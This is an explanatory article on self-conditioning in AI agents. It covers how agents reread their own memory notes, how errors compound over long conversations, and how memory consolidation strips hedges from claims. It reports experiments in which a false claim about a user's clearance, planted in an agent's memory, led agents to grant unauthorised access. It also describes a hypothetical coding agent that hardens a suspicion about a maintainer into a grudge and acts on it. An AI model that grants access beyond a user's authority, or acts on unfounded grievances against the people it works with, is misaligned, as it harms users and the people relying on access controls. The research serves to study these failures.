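# Self-conditioning loops: what happens when AI agents read their own earlier memory entries

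## How an agent's memory feeds back into its own reasoning

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or searching a database, the software carries it out, and the model receives the result and proposes the next action. Many agents also have a memory, where they save notes during one job to read at the start of the next, so part of their input is text they wrote themselves, perhaps months earlier. Self-conditioning is the effect that a model's own earlier output has on what it produces next when it reads that output again. The worry is that rereading its notes could lead an agent to act on a tentative conclusion, a plan or a grievance as if it were settled, although nothing has happened since to settle it.

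### Models, context windows and sessions

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far. The software draws one, adds it to the input and runs the model again. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities, and ordinary use doesn't change them, so the model retains nothing once a reply is finished. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this property statelessness in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, and say it causes agents to repeat the same reasoning errors from task to task.

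A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation only because the application sends the transcript back to the model at every turn. When the conversation outgrows the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once, the application has to cut something. ChatGPT drops part of the history and favours the newest and most relevant material, according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave. OpenAI warns that the user may not know which parts the model can still see.

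Each message in the transcript has a role, a label for where the text came from. System messages hold standing instructions. OpenAI reserves this role for itself and gives application developers a separate "developer" role, while many other companies use "system" for both. User messages come from the person using the application, assistant messages are the model's replies, and tool messages contain the output of programs the model called. The application sets these labels, and a developer can send "assistant" messages that the model never produced, so a role is weak evidence of authorship. A role also affects a message's authority. In the October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*, which OpenAI has since revised, system, developer and user messages have authority to instruct the model by default, but assistant and tool messages do not.

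A session is one run of an agent with its own context. When the session ends, that context is lost, and the next session starts with only what the software has stored. A memory entry is text that an agent saved in one session and that the software places in its context in a later one. Memory entries are enough to change an agent's behavior over time even if its weights are fixed, because the same model behaves differently when given different text. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) contrasts such agents with "episodic" ones that reset after every task. A designer can reason about the safety of an episodic agent one task at a time, but this is not enough once stored text can shape the agent's next action.

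### What agents store

Five kinds of stored text account for most current designs. The last column of the table gives common practice, and applications vary.

| Stored text | Who writes it | When the model reads it | Role in which it usually returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note files | The agent, while it works | At the start of a session, or when the agent opens the file | Tool, or text the software inserts at the start |
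| Extracted facts | A separate model run over past conversations | At the start, or when a search finds a match | System or developer |
| Summaries | A model, when the history gets too long | At once, in place of the older turns | User, assistant or system |
| Reflections on failures | The model, after a failed attempt | Before the next attempt | User or system, as part of the prompt |
| Retrieved trajectories | The software, as a log | When a new task resembles an old one | User or system, as worked examples |

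Note files are the simplest case. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, describes a directory of files that Claude can create, edit and delete. When a developer turns the tool on, Anthropic adds an instruction to the system prompt telling Claude to check the memory directory before doing anything else and to record "status / progress / thoughts etc" as it works. Because the instruction includes "thoughts", Claude may store half-formed ideas alongside facts.

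Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, MEMORY.md, at the start of every session, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. Claude opens the more detailed files when it needs them. A separate file, CLAUDE.md, holds instructions from the people on the project, and the software delivers it as a user message. A user can also ask Claude to add a line to CLAUDE.md, and Claude then receives that line as part of a user message, even though Claude wrote it.

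Consolidation is the step in which a model rewrites conversations or action records into shorter stored text, including extracted facts. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a user who corrects the date format on three separate days, which becomes one stored line, "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". ChatGPT does this with a background process called "dreaming", which picks memories out of the chat history, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*. The model that later reads such a fact did not decide to write it down during a conversation. Consolidation also produces summaries. Anthropic's version, compaction, runs on the company's servers as a conversation nears the limit of the context window.

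In Reflexion, a system from 2023, a model that fails a task writes a reflection, a note on what went wrong, and the software puts it before the prompt for the next try. Du reports that Reflexion solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without reflection. ExpeL, a later system, compares successful and failed attempts and keeps the rules of thumb that distinguish the two.

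A trajectory is the raw record of what an agent saw and did during a task. Storing one requires no judgement by a model, but Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that a record of what happened doesn't guarantee that the agent's actions, or its explanations of them, were correct.

When an agent rereads its own words, they usually arrive as a tool result or as part of someone else's message rather than in the assistant role, which can give them more authority. Under OpenAI's rules, a sentence in an assistant message has no authority by default, but the same sentence in plain text inside a developer message is a candidate instruction. An application can prevent this by marking the stored text as quoted, since quoted text also has no authority by default. A different agent may also have written the entry. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*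 describes memory stores that several agents share, with a log of which agent and session each entry came from.

### The loop

Writing, reading, acting and rewriting form a cycle, and Wang and colleagues give it a compact notation. In simplified form, let M be everything in memory. When a task arrives, a retrieval step R selects some of it as context:

C = R(task, M)

The agent then works on the task and produces a trajectory e:

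e ∼ π(· | task, C)

Here π stands for the agent's policy, the probabilities with which the fixed model takes one action or another given the task and the context, and the sign ∼ means that e is a random draw from them. Finally an update step U turns the old memory into a new one:

M′ = U(M, e)

The next session reads the updated memory, M′. Du stresses that the update operation U may merge, summarise or delete entries as well as append them. Du also stresses that the policy and the memory operations affect each other, so "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream".

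A hypothetical coding agent contributes patches to an open-source library. In session 1, the maintainer, who decides which changes go in, closes a patch two minutes after it arrives and leaves no comment. The agent writes in its notes: "the maintainer may be rejecting my patches without reading them". Session 2 begins with an empty context window, and the software loads the note. After reading it, the agent might submit its next patch as usual, shorten the explanation because it expects nobody to read it, or open with a pointed question about the last rejection. At the end of the session, the agent revises the file. It can keep, reword or delete the line, and it will probably add something about session 2.

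By session 3, the original suspicion can reach the agent through the first note, if it is still there, and through the account of session 2, which the note helped shape. If the agent asked its pointed question and the maintainer answered curtly, that answer really happened, and it stays in the record even if the first note is deleted.

The cycle can also break at any step, so a saved note may not influence the agent's later reasoning. The software never loads a line that falls after the 200th in the index. The model may ignore a line that is in its context; Du notes that agents sometimes ignore retrieved records or use them inconsistently. The update may also drop the line.

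### Persistence, amplification and entrenchment

After five sessions, the maintainer note may no longer affect the agent, because the line is gone or nothing loads it. In that case, the agent submits its next patch as it would to a stranger.

A stored conclusion may persist, which means only that it is still present and in use in later sessions, as memory is meant to allow. For example, a note that a maintainer may prefer smaller patches has persisted if it keeps the same words, including the "may", and the agent still uses it to ask whether the maintainer would prefer smaller patches.

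Amplification occurs when a stored conclusion becomes stronger, broader or more confident without new evidence. For example, an agent's note about a rejected patch may grow into "the maintainer rejects my patches without reading them" or "this project ignores outside contributors", even though no further rejection has occurred.

A stored conclusion is entrenched when it resists contrary evidence more than the same claim would without the agent's own record of it. For example, an agent may keep treating its patches as unread even after the maintainer has sent one back with detailed comments on individual lines. A note can become entrenched without its claim becoming broader. It might still say only that the maintainer "may" not be reading the patches, however many careful reviews the agent receives. An agent can also broaden a note into a sweeping claim without entrenching it, if it drops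 the claim at the first counterexample.

Any of these except fading can produce a standing commitment, meaning a stored conclusion or plan that later sessions act on by default without re-examining the reasons for it. For example, the agent might send all its patches to a different maintainer from then on. Much of memory's value comes from these commitments, because they save the time that re-examination would take. Anthropic recommends that long software projects keep a progress log because each new session can then resume "without re-exploring the code base or retracing earlier decisions".

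An agent that sticks to an old note may be acting correctly. Du compares memory to the belief state in a partially observable decision problem, where the agent cannot see the true state of the world and has to act on an internal summary of its observations. The ideal summary is a sufficient statistic, which keeps everything in the history that is relevant to the choice, so the agent loses nothing by discarding the rest. Memory can also improve performance substantially. On MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks across several sessions, Du reports that completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when a model with only a long context window replaced an agent with active memory.

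An example with invented numbers shows how far an agent can reasonably rely on an earlier note. Suppose one maintainer in ten rejects patches unread, so the odds before any contact are 1 to 9. Suppose also that a rejection within two minutes and without comments is four times as likely from a maintainer who does not read patches as from one who does. After session 1 the odds are 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%, so "may be" is fair wording for the note. The detailed comments that arrive next are eight times as likely from a maintainer who does read patches, so the odds fall to 4 to 72, or about 5%. A newcomer who saw only the comments would put the odds at 1 to 72, or about 1.4%. The agent's estimate is still nearly four times the newcomer's, which is reasonable because its memory holds an event that the newcomer never saw.

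An agent with a note should therefore be compared with one that has the log of the two-minute rejection but no note of its own about what the rejection meant, rather than with a newcomer. Both agents should end up near 5%. If the one with the note stays at 30%, the difference is entrenchment. In amplification, an agent rereads its note and counts it as a second rejection, which multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 9, or 64%, from a single event.

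This calculation is hard to do with real notes. The line about the maintainer records a conclusion but leaves out the two minutes, so an agent in session 5 cannot tell whether it is based on one rejection or twenty. Du describes a partial remedy called reflection grounding, in which the agent must cite specific episodes for each lesson it stores, though those episodes may be unrepresentative. Notes also go out of date. Neowin reports that in OpenAI's internal evaluations, ChatGPT's memory scored 52.2% on accuracy over time in 2025 and 75.1% after the 2026 upgrade, so an agent should still give older notes somewhat less weight.

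Retrieval alone can also make an agent resist new evidence. Ding and colleagues describe a summary from months ago that overrides fresh evidence because it "retrieves more strongly", meaning that the search ranks the old text higher. If the maintainer's detailed comments never reach the context window, the model cannot weigh them, and an observer who sees only the agent's behaviour could easily mistake a ranking problem for stubbornness.

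## How models repeat and multiply their own errors within one session

A language model rereads its own output even within a single session, and researchers documented problems from this long before agents had memory. Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2019 that models which always choose a highly probable continuation tend to repeat the same phrase over and over. In 2022 Xu and colleagues found that each repetition of a sentence makes the model more likely to repeat it again. Zhang and colleagues (2023) described snowballing hallucinations, in which a model that opened with a wrong answer went on to invent false claims to support it. The model could often recognise those claims as false when asked about them separately.

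Ranzato and colleagues had already described a possible cause in 2015. A model learns from text that people wrote, but in use it continues text that it wrote itself, including mistakes of a kind it rarely saw in training. They called this exposure bias and proposed reinforcement learning, which rewards whole outputs, to teach models to correct their mistakes.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, looked for the same effect between the turns of a conversation. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. On every turn the user sends one word, and the model must look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with only the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, and the user sends them in that order, the correct replies are 88 and then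 57. The prompt supplies all the knowledge and the user supplies the plan, so the model only has to carry it out.

The test covered seven open models with 4 to 32 billion weights each. All but the two smallest were almost perfectly accurate on the first step, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The models made almost no errors when tested separately on looking up numbers and adding them. They had difficulty keeping the total while doing both.

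Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. For example, a model that wrongly has 60 and adds 5 to get 65 passes. If models had a small, constant chance of error, this turn accuracy would stay level through the conversation, but it fell. The decline could have come from the length of the input, since models often do worse as their input gets longer, whatever it contains. Or the model might have been reacting to its own earlier mistakes, which is the narrower sense in which Sinha and colleagues use "self-conditioning".

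To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial totals in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contains no errors, any loss of accuracy since turn 1 must come from length. If accuracy then drops as the share of wrong totals rises, length can't explain the drop, because it hasn't changed. This kind of experiment is necessary because a model that is bad at a task will make errors both early and late, even if the early ones don't cause the late ones.

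Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value even after a flawless history, and it fell further with every increase in the share of errors. Making the model bigger helped only with the first problem. Models with more than 200 billion weights, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns on a flawless history but still got worse as the history filled with errors.

Sinha and colleagues then looked for the effect in more realistic tasks, using failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimated that something like self-conditioning appeared in 48% of the failures on ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based world), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 20% on GAIA (questions that require search and other tools). One WebShop agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. These figures are much weaker evidence than the running-sum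 results. Sinha's team judged the cases by hand, from annotations that mention an agent repeating its mistakes, and an agent may repeat a failed search because it has no better idea.

### What happens after the first error

The same paper has a formula for how long a model can go without a mistake. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never repairs an error. The chance of t flawless steps is p multiplied by itself t times. Setting that equal to a target success rate s and solving for the number of steps gives the horizon:

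H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, the horizon is ln(0.5) / ln(0.99), or about 69 steps. A model that gets 99% of steps right has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At p = 0.999 the horizon is about 693 steps, which is why Sinha and colleagues argue that tiny gains in accuracy per step can produce very large gains on long tasks.

The formula stops counting at the first error, and that is exactly where self-conditioning begins. A simple chain with two states and invented numbers shows what follows. Suppose a model errs 1% of the time after a correct answer, and with some higher probability b after a wrong one. In the long run the share of wrong answers, w, has to satisfy w = 0.01 × (1 − w) + b × w, which gives:

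w = 0.01 / (1.01 − b)

| Chance of an error right after an error (b) | Long-run share of wrong answers | Average length of a run of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1 step |
| 50% | 2% | 2 steps |
| 90% | 9% | 10 steps |
| 99% | 50% | 100 steps |

The horizon is 69 steps in every row because the models behave the same way until their first mistake. A benchmark that ends a run at the first error would give all four the same score, even though one of them is eventually wrong half the time.

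In this chain, a single correct answer resets the risk of error. A real transcript keeps all the earlier mistakes, and *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches that case with a formula in which every past error adds to the present risk. If q is the failure probability with a clean history and c is the strength of the carry-over, the risk at step t is roughly q × (1 + c)^(t−1). With q at 1% and c at 0.05, the risk reaches about 11% by step 50. By step 96 the formula gives a probability above one, so it can only describe the early part of a run. The paper offers it as an intuition and doesn't fit it to data. Sinha's experiment doesn't settle which account is more accurate, because a history with more wrong totals is usually also more likely to end with one.

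### Mistakes as examples to follow

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is a harmful form of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. Their prompt opened with a few worked examples for the models to copy. The model's own replies followed in the same format, so they acted as further examples. The most likely continuation of a transcript full of wrong sums is another wrong sum. This would explain why using larger models didn't help, since they are better at finding the likely continuation.

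This remains a hypothesis, but a side result fits it well. Some models were told to reason step by step before answering. When the software removed that reasoning from earlier turns and left only the answers, the models soon stopped reasoning and copied the form of their past replies, even though the instruction was still there. Keeping the reasoning in the history didn't eliminate self-conditioning either.

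Thinking models, which reinforcement learning has trained to reason at length before each reply, behaved differently. They reason in a separate passage that the software deletes before the next turn. With thinking switched on, the accuracy of the Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier total in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may shift a model from continuing the text in front of it towards getting the task right, much as Ranzato had hoped. Alternatively, deleting the old reasoning may weaken the influence of earlier turns, so that the model works out each turn afresh. The reasoning passages didn't refer back to earlier answers, which fits either explanation. The task also allowed a model to add up the numbers again from the beginning, because all the user's messages were still in the transcript.

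Hiding earlier turns also helped models that don't use thinking. When the researchers kept only the most recent turns in Gemma3 12B's context, the model lasted longer the fewer turns they kept. This is an easy fix for a running sum, where each total depends only on the previous total and the new word, but few real tasks need so little history. Asking models to check their previous total before continuing gave mixed results. Gemma3 models did better in the early turns, then filled their context with checking and collapsed sooner, while the Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Finding an error may be harder than fixing it. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models struggled to correct themselves unaided but could often fix an error once told where it was.

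Thinking does not dependably solve the problem, because a chain of reasoning is itself a long text that the model writes and rereads. *FoE* (2026), a study of reasoning models, describes models that reuse wrong values and assumptions within one chain and make "corrections" that change the wording but keep the underlying error. However, *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such models often reach the right answer after researchers plant an error in their reasoning.

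### Wrong turns in conversation

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as writing a Python function or solving a maths word problem, into fragments that a simulated user revealed one at a time. One conversation opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and only later mentions how fast Jay makes snowballs and how fast they melt. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores were 39% lower on average than when the model got the full instruction at once. When all the fragments came in a single message, the models kept 95% of their original score, so the splitting itself did little harm.

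Most of the loss was in reliability. The score in a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same conversation more than doubled. Models tended to propose a complete answer too early, fill in the missing details with guesses, and then rely on that answer when the real details arrived. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies contained more guesses.

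In a small follow-up with two models, the user restated the whole request at the end of the conversation. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when it received the same list of fragments in a fresh conversation. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5 with the restatement and 84.4 in a fresh conversation. The final message held the same information in both conditions, so the gap of 14 to 18 points must come from the earlier conversation.

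Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the diagnosis and attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than a lack of ability. That seems to explain well why a model guesses wrong at first, but it explains less well why the wrong guess still hurts performance after the user has spelled everything out.

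The conversation before the restatement contains both the user's fragments and the model's attempts, so Laban's comparison can't show that the model's own words caused the damage. Two later studies removed the model's replies and kept the user's messages. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced each earlier reply with a placeholder, and accuracy on the maths problems partly recovered. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ran 48 such problems with and without the replies. GPT-4o-mini solved 69% with its own replies and 90% without them, and Mistral-7B solved 6% with them and 35% without. A third model, Llama-4 Scout, also did better without its replies, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

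Mistral-7B had to end each reply with either an answer or a statement that it needed more information. Early in a conversation, the statement was usually correct. When its context included its earlier replies, the model tended to keep making that statement at the last turn, when it already had all the information. A model can therefore repeat behaviour that was correct at first even after it stops being correct.

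### Inheriting an error and making a new one

After a wrong total, a model can carry the error forward with correct arithmetic, which makes every later total wrong, or it can become more likely to make new errors. Sinha's turn accuracy measures only the new errors. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows how reliably a model can carry a value forward. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write a running count, do a small processing task, and say whether the record had appeared before. Serval scored these components separately. The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps, but the error rate for spotting duplicates rose from about 0.2% to 1.1% per step after step 200. The rise persisted in an exploratory check that counted only steps with no earlier errors in the history, though that check rests on a handful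 of errors. This suggests that self-conditioning does not cause all late failures.

Serval then altered one of the model's own past answers so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. The instructions did ask it to carry the count forward, so it may have been at least partly following instructions. When a message with the true count came before every new record, all 20 runs returned to the right number, typically after one step.

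A single reminder was much less reliable. In another trial, Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, which broke the count in 15 of 20 runs, and gave the model one reminder after its first error. The count recovered and stayed correct to the end in 4 of those 15 runs. In 4 others it recovered and then went wrong again, and in 5 it never recovered. The remaining two recovered briefly or ran out of steps. The reminder gave the correct number only once, while the model kept producing wrong ones.

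### Tests on newer models

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into the context of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either as the user's suggestion or as the assistant's own earlier reply. Performance dropped by 38% on maths and 40% on coding. Across their tests, which also covered seven small open models, going from one repeated mistake to five lowered performance by another 14% or more. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers picked the planted error at random from the wrong options, so the model wasn't simply returning to a mistake it was already prone to. Their baseline has no earlier answer in the context, whereas Sinha compared histories of equal length, but one short wrong answer adds so little text that length is unlikely to explain the drop. Reinforcement learning on conversations with planted mistakes partly fixed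 the problem, improving results in bad contexts by 43% to 60% over the same training without them.

Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 answer 729 user turns from real chats. Another model flagged 14.3% of the replies for carrying over an error, an assumption or a habit from an earlier assistant reply. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, every flag disappeared in the three most common categories, which covered 96 cases. That rules out length as the cause. It is weaker evidence for anything more, because a model is unlikely to repeat an invented fact that is no longer in its context.

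On long data-analysis jobs, *LongDS-Bench* (2026) attributes between 52% (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi-K2.6) of failed turns to problems specific to long work. The largest group is inherited errors, in which a turn is correct in itself but starts from a wrong earlier result. Other results are milder. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on the opening request to 68.6% on the second follow-up. Most models dropped mainly at the first follow-up and then held roughly steady, and Opus 4.8 regained some ground at the second. A self-reinforcing loop should get worse with each turn, but the test had only three turns, and its scoring may have penalised later ones. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) repeated Laban's test on systems that search documents before answering. Performance still dropped, but at least one model kept nearly all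 of its single-turn performance.

### From transcripts to notes

Some of this should apply to an agent's memory. A wrong statement in the context can survive indefinitely if the model checks it only against its own earlier output. These errors are also hard to spot from outside. In a second study, Şenol had models track budgets and stock levels over 100 turns, and accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within about 20 turns. Meanwhile, GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers to the same question became more alike, so anyone watching for signs of confusion would have seen a coherent model.

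But the errors in all these experiments are earlier answers in the same conversation, and memory entries are a different kind of text. The wrong totals appeared in the assistant role, in the exact format required for the next answer, sometimes a hundred in a row. A note is usually one line of prose that comes back in a tool result or system message. If self-conditioning works by imitating examples, a note that reads "the maintainer may be rejecting my patches without reading them" gives the model very little to imitate. It could still do harm as a premise, as the wrong count did. Whether a model also sticks to a claim because it can see that the claim is its own is a separate question, as is what happens when memory carries an error from one task into the next.

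Starting a new session also stops the model from copying the old transcript, as the sliding window did for Gemma3. Huang and colleagues found that replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better answers than keeping the full reply, so a short note may well be safer than a long history, though much depends on whether the note is correct. When Şenol replaced the transcript with a summary of the current state, accuracy after turn 20 was 65% to 71%, compared with about 10% with the full history. But an exact program computed that summary, and Şenol expects summaries that a model writes for itself to do worse.

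The finding that thinking models avoid self-conditioning may be the hardest one to transfer to agents that read their own notes in a new session. The models could ignore a hundred wrong totals because the user's words were still in the context, so they could recompute the sum from scratch. An agent in a new session often has the total in its notes but not the words it would need to recompute it.

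## How tentative reasoning loses its hedges when it is written to memory

An agent that starts a session with only its notes relies on them to preserve its earlier reasoning, including how sure it was. A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as uncertain or second-hand, such as "probably" or "a user said". Hedges often disappear when the agent writes its notes, and it usually can't restore them in the next session.

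### What the writing model has to produce

Many memory systems consolidate conversations with a prompt that a developer wrote in advance. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave a model a short prompt to extract "durable facts" as "short standalone statements" that "a later agent can rely on". A suspicion isn't a durable fact, so the model has to leave it out or record it as a fact. A standalone statement has to make sense without the conversation, so it can lose the speaker, date and tone that the conversation supplied.

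Some instructions for writing memory deliberately leave out the source of a fact. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapted the writing instructions of several widely used memory systems. The version modelled on Mem0, a popular memory product, asks for one fact per entry and excludes any record of where the fact came from. Training can also discourage hedges. In *TrustMem* (2026), a system from researchers at Samsung and Notre Dame, part of the training reward is one minus the length of the final memory divided by the length of everything the model read, so the extra words in a hedge lower that part of the reward. To balance this, a second model checks each update for omissions, distortions and inventions. These errors fell by 40%, 79% and 50% respectively, compared with the best competing system for each.

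Developers can also instruct agents to record uncertainty. The consolidation prompt in *H-Mem* (2026) calls for "canonical long-term memories", but it requires at least two source events for each one and includes instructions to record conflicting evidence rather than choose a side. Under the two-event minimum, one rejected patch could not have become a consolidated memory. The agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) gets a memory file with instructions in the header to mark uncertainty and label unverified entries as hypotheses.

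### One note, rewritten four times

The maintainer note shows where each loss can happen. The entries below are invented, and each is a plausible shortening of the one above it.

| Stored text | What a reader can no longer tell |
|---|---|
| "3 March: patch closed after two minutes, no comment" | Nothing lost yet |
| "The maintainer may be rejecting my patches without reading them" | The date, the two minutes, and that there was only one patch |
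| "The maintainer rejects my patches without reading them" | That this was a guess |
| "The maintainer doesn't read patches" | Whose patches they were, and whether the agent inferred this or the maintainer admitted it |
| "Outside patches go unread here, so keep explanations short" | That the claim was about one person |

The agent itself makes the first cut while the rejection is still in its context, and "patch" has already become "patches".

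A later session can't undo this, because different histories can produce the same entry. Suppose the consolidation step C turns two histories, one with strong evidence for a claim and one with weak evidence, into the same text m:

C(H₁) = C(H₂) = m

The next session receives m and a new task, and its probability of taking any action is the same in both cases. However capable the model is, it can treat the cases differently only if it has information besides m that distinguishes them.

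The missing hedge then limits how far new evidence can lower a reader's confidence. In the earlier example, detailed review comments brought a 31% suspicion down to about 5%. A reader who takes the flat note as 95% certain starts from odds of 19 to 1, and the same comments lower those odds only to 19 to 8, which is still 70%. This reader updates correctly but looks entrenched because the flat note made its starting confidence too high.

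*Belief Memory* (2026) describes the general problem as storing a point estimate, a single conclusion in place of the probabilities of all the possible conclusions. Once the alternatives are gone, only new evidence can bring them back. Even a good point estimate would have been better than the flat note about the maintainer. The suspicion that the maintainer doesn't read patches had a probability of only 31%, so a system that stored its best guess would have recorded that the maintainer does read them.

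Zhan and colleagues measured how often models lose track of a claim's source when they write it to memory. They built 350 pairs of conversations in which the same claim came either directly from the user or from a source with no authority over the user's affairs, such as a third-party report or an assistant's suggestion. Seven models then wrote memories under seven sets of instructions. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some weakly sourced claims looked authoritative in memory, and the remaining combination stored none of these claims. On average, the models made 17.8% of the weakly sourced claims look authoritative, kept 8.2% with their status intact and left out the rest. So about two thirds of the claims that reached memory had lost the limits on their use.

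### Summaries broader than their source

In the later rows of the table, a past event becomes a general rule and then a piece of advice. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, counted similar changes in model-written summaries. They compared 4,900 summaries with the original abstracts and articles, looking for conclusions that moved from a specific group to a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"), from the past tense to the present, or from a finding to a recommendation. The table shows the same shift in tense when a maintainer who "rejected" a patch becomes one who "rejects" patches.

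Three of the ten models, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion compared with expert-written summaries of the same medical articles. Asking for accuracy almost doubled the odds compared with a plain request. Setting the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0 cut the odds by 76%. The three Claude models showed no significant difference from the original abstracts.

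The study is useful here because the models broadened claims while only summarising, without being asked to write durable facts. But the newest models tested date from early 2025, and Peters and Chin-Yee counted a summary as too broad whenever it went beyond its source, without judging whether the evidence supported the broader claim.

### How an agent acts on flat and hedged wording

Losing a hedge matters only if the hedge would have affected the agent's decision. Kwon's single-author preprint from June 2026 tests this with an access-control agent that decides whether a fictional user, Alice, may open a resource. The clearance levels, from lowest to highest, are viewer, editor, admin and owner. The agent can grant a request, deny it, or escalate it if it can't determine Alice's clearance. Alice is a viewer, but Kwon put the false claim that she is an admin in the agent's prompt, varied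 the wording, and counted unauthorised grants. All models ran at temperature 0.

| Wording of the false claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat, attributed to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat, falsely attributed to an official record | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
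| "reportedly" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81% figure repeats because the mix of requests was fixed. Models that accepted the claim granted every request an admin was entitled to and refused only those that needed an owner. Kwon constructed every scenario, so the percentages don't estimate how often deployed agents go wrong.

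Expressing doubt made a much larger difference than naming a source, which had almost no effect. The pattern mostly held in a second task, where an agent approved expenses against an inflated budget figure. All five models over-approved 38% of requests when the figure was stated flatly, whoever it came from, and at most 5% when the memory said that nobody had reconciled it. "Probably" was much weaker there. It cut Haiku's rate to 5%, but Sonnet's was still 33%, and the rates for GPT-4o mini and Qwen didn't change. When Kwon understated Alice's clearance instead, flat wording led agents to refuse legitimate requests.

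"Reportedly" is the exception among the hedges. It tells the reader that the claim is second-hand, but four of the five models treated it exactly like a flat statement. Kwon found that GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned the doubt in their reasons for granting, and sometimes rewrote "reportedly an admin" as "an admin". Sonnet mentioned the doubt in 18 of 19 grants but granted anyway. So keeping "reportedly" in a note may have no effect on a model that doesn't notice it and little effect on one that does. GPT-5.4, the strongest model Kwon tried, made unauthorised grants in only 5% of cases across "reportedly" and two similar wordings, which suggests that better models will make this mistake less often.

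### Where the confidence comes from

Kwon then had memory software write the entries. Mem0 and LangMem, which consolidate conversations, both stored a casual remark about Alice's promotion as a plain fact in all ten runs. A third store kept each message word for word, along with its speaker.

This is weaker evidence of hedge loss than it sounds, because most of the planted remarks, though casual, contained no hedge, so the products often had no "probably" to remove. Instead, they dropped the sign that someone had merely said it. Kwon's automatic measure counted a record as rewritten if it lacked words such as "said" or "noted". A smaller test with real hedges was more informative. Zep, a memory service that tries to reconcile new facts with old ones, never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact in 12 trials, but it turned 11 of 12 rumours and all 12 claims attributed to someone into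 flat facts. Keeping the original message without a warning made only Sonnet hold back, and the other four agents granted as often as before.

This can cause harm even when no one plants anything in memory. Kwon built longer sessions in which a user mentioned that Alice was an admin, which was true at the time, and unrelated conversation followed. When someone said in the same session that her access had ended, Mem0 and LangMem recorded her as a viewer or noted that the promotion had been reversed, and Sonnet, the agent deciding on requests, made no unauthorised grants. When the change happened in a session the memory never covered, the old fact stayed in memory, and Sonnet made unauthorised grants on 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

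In this case the user's remark was true when they made it, so consolidation had little doubt to remove, but the entry didn't indicate that the information might go out of date. Kwon writes that such facts carry no trace of their age, but Mem0's example record contains an approximate date. LangMem's record uses "last week", which is worse than no date because it will still read "last week" a year later.

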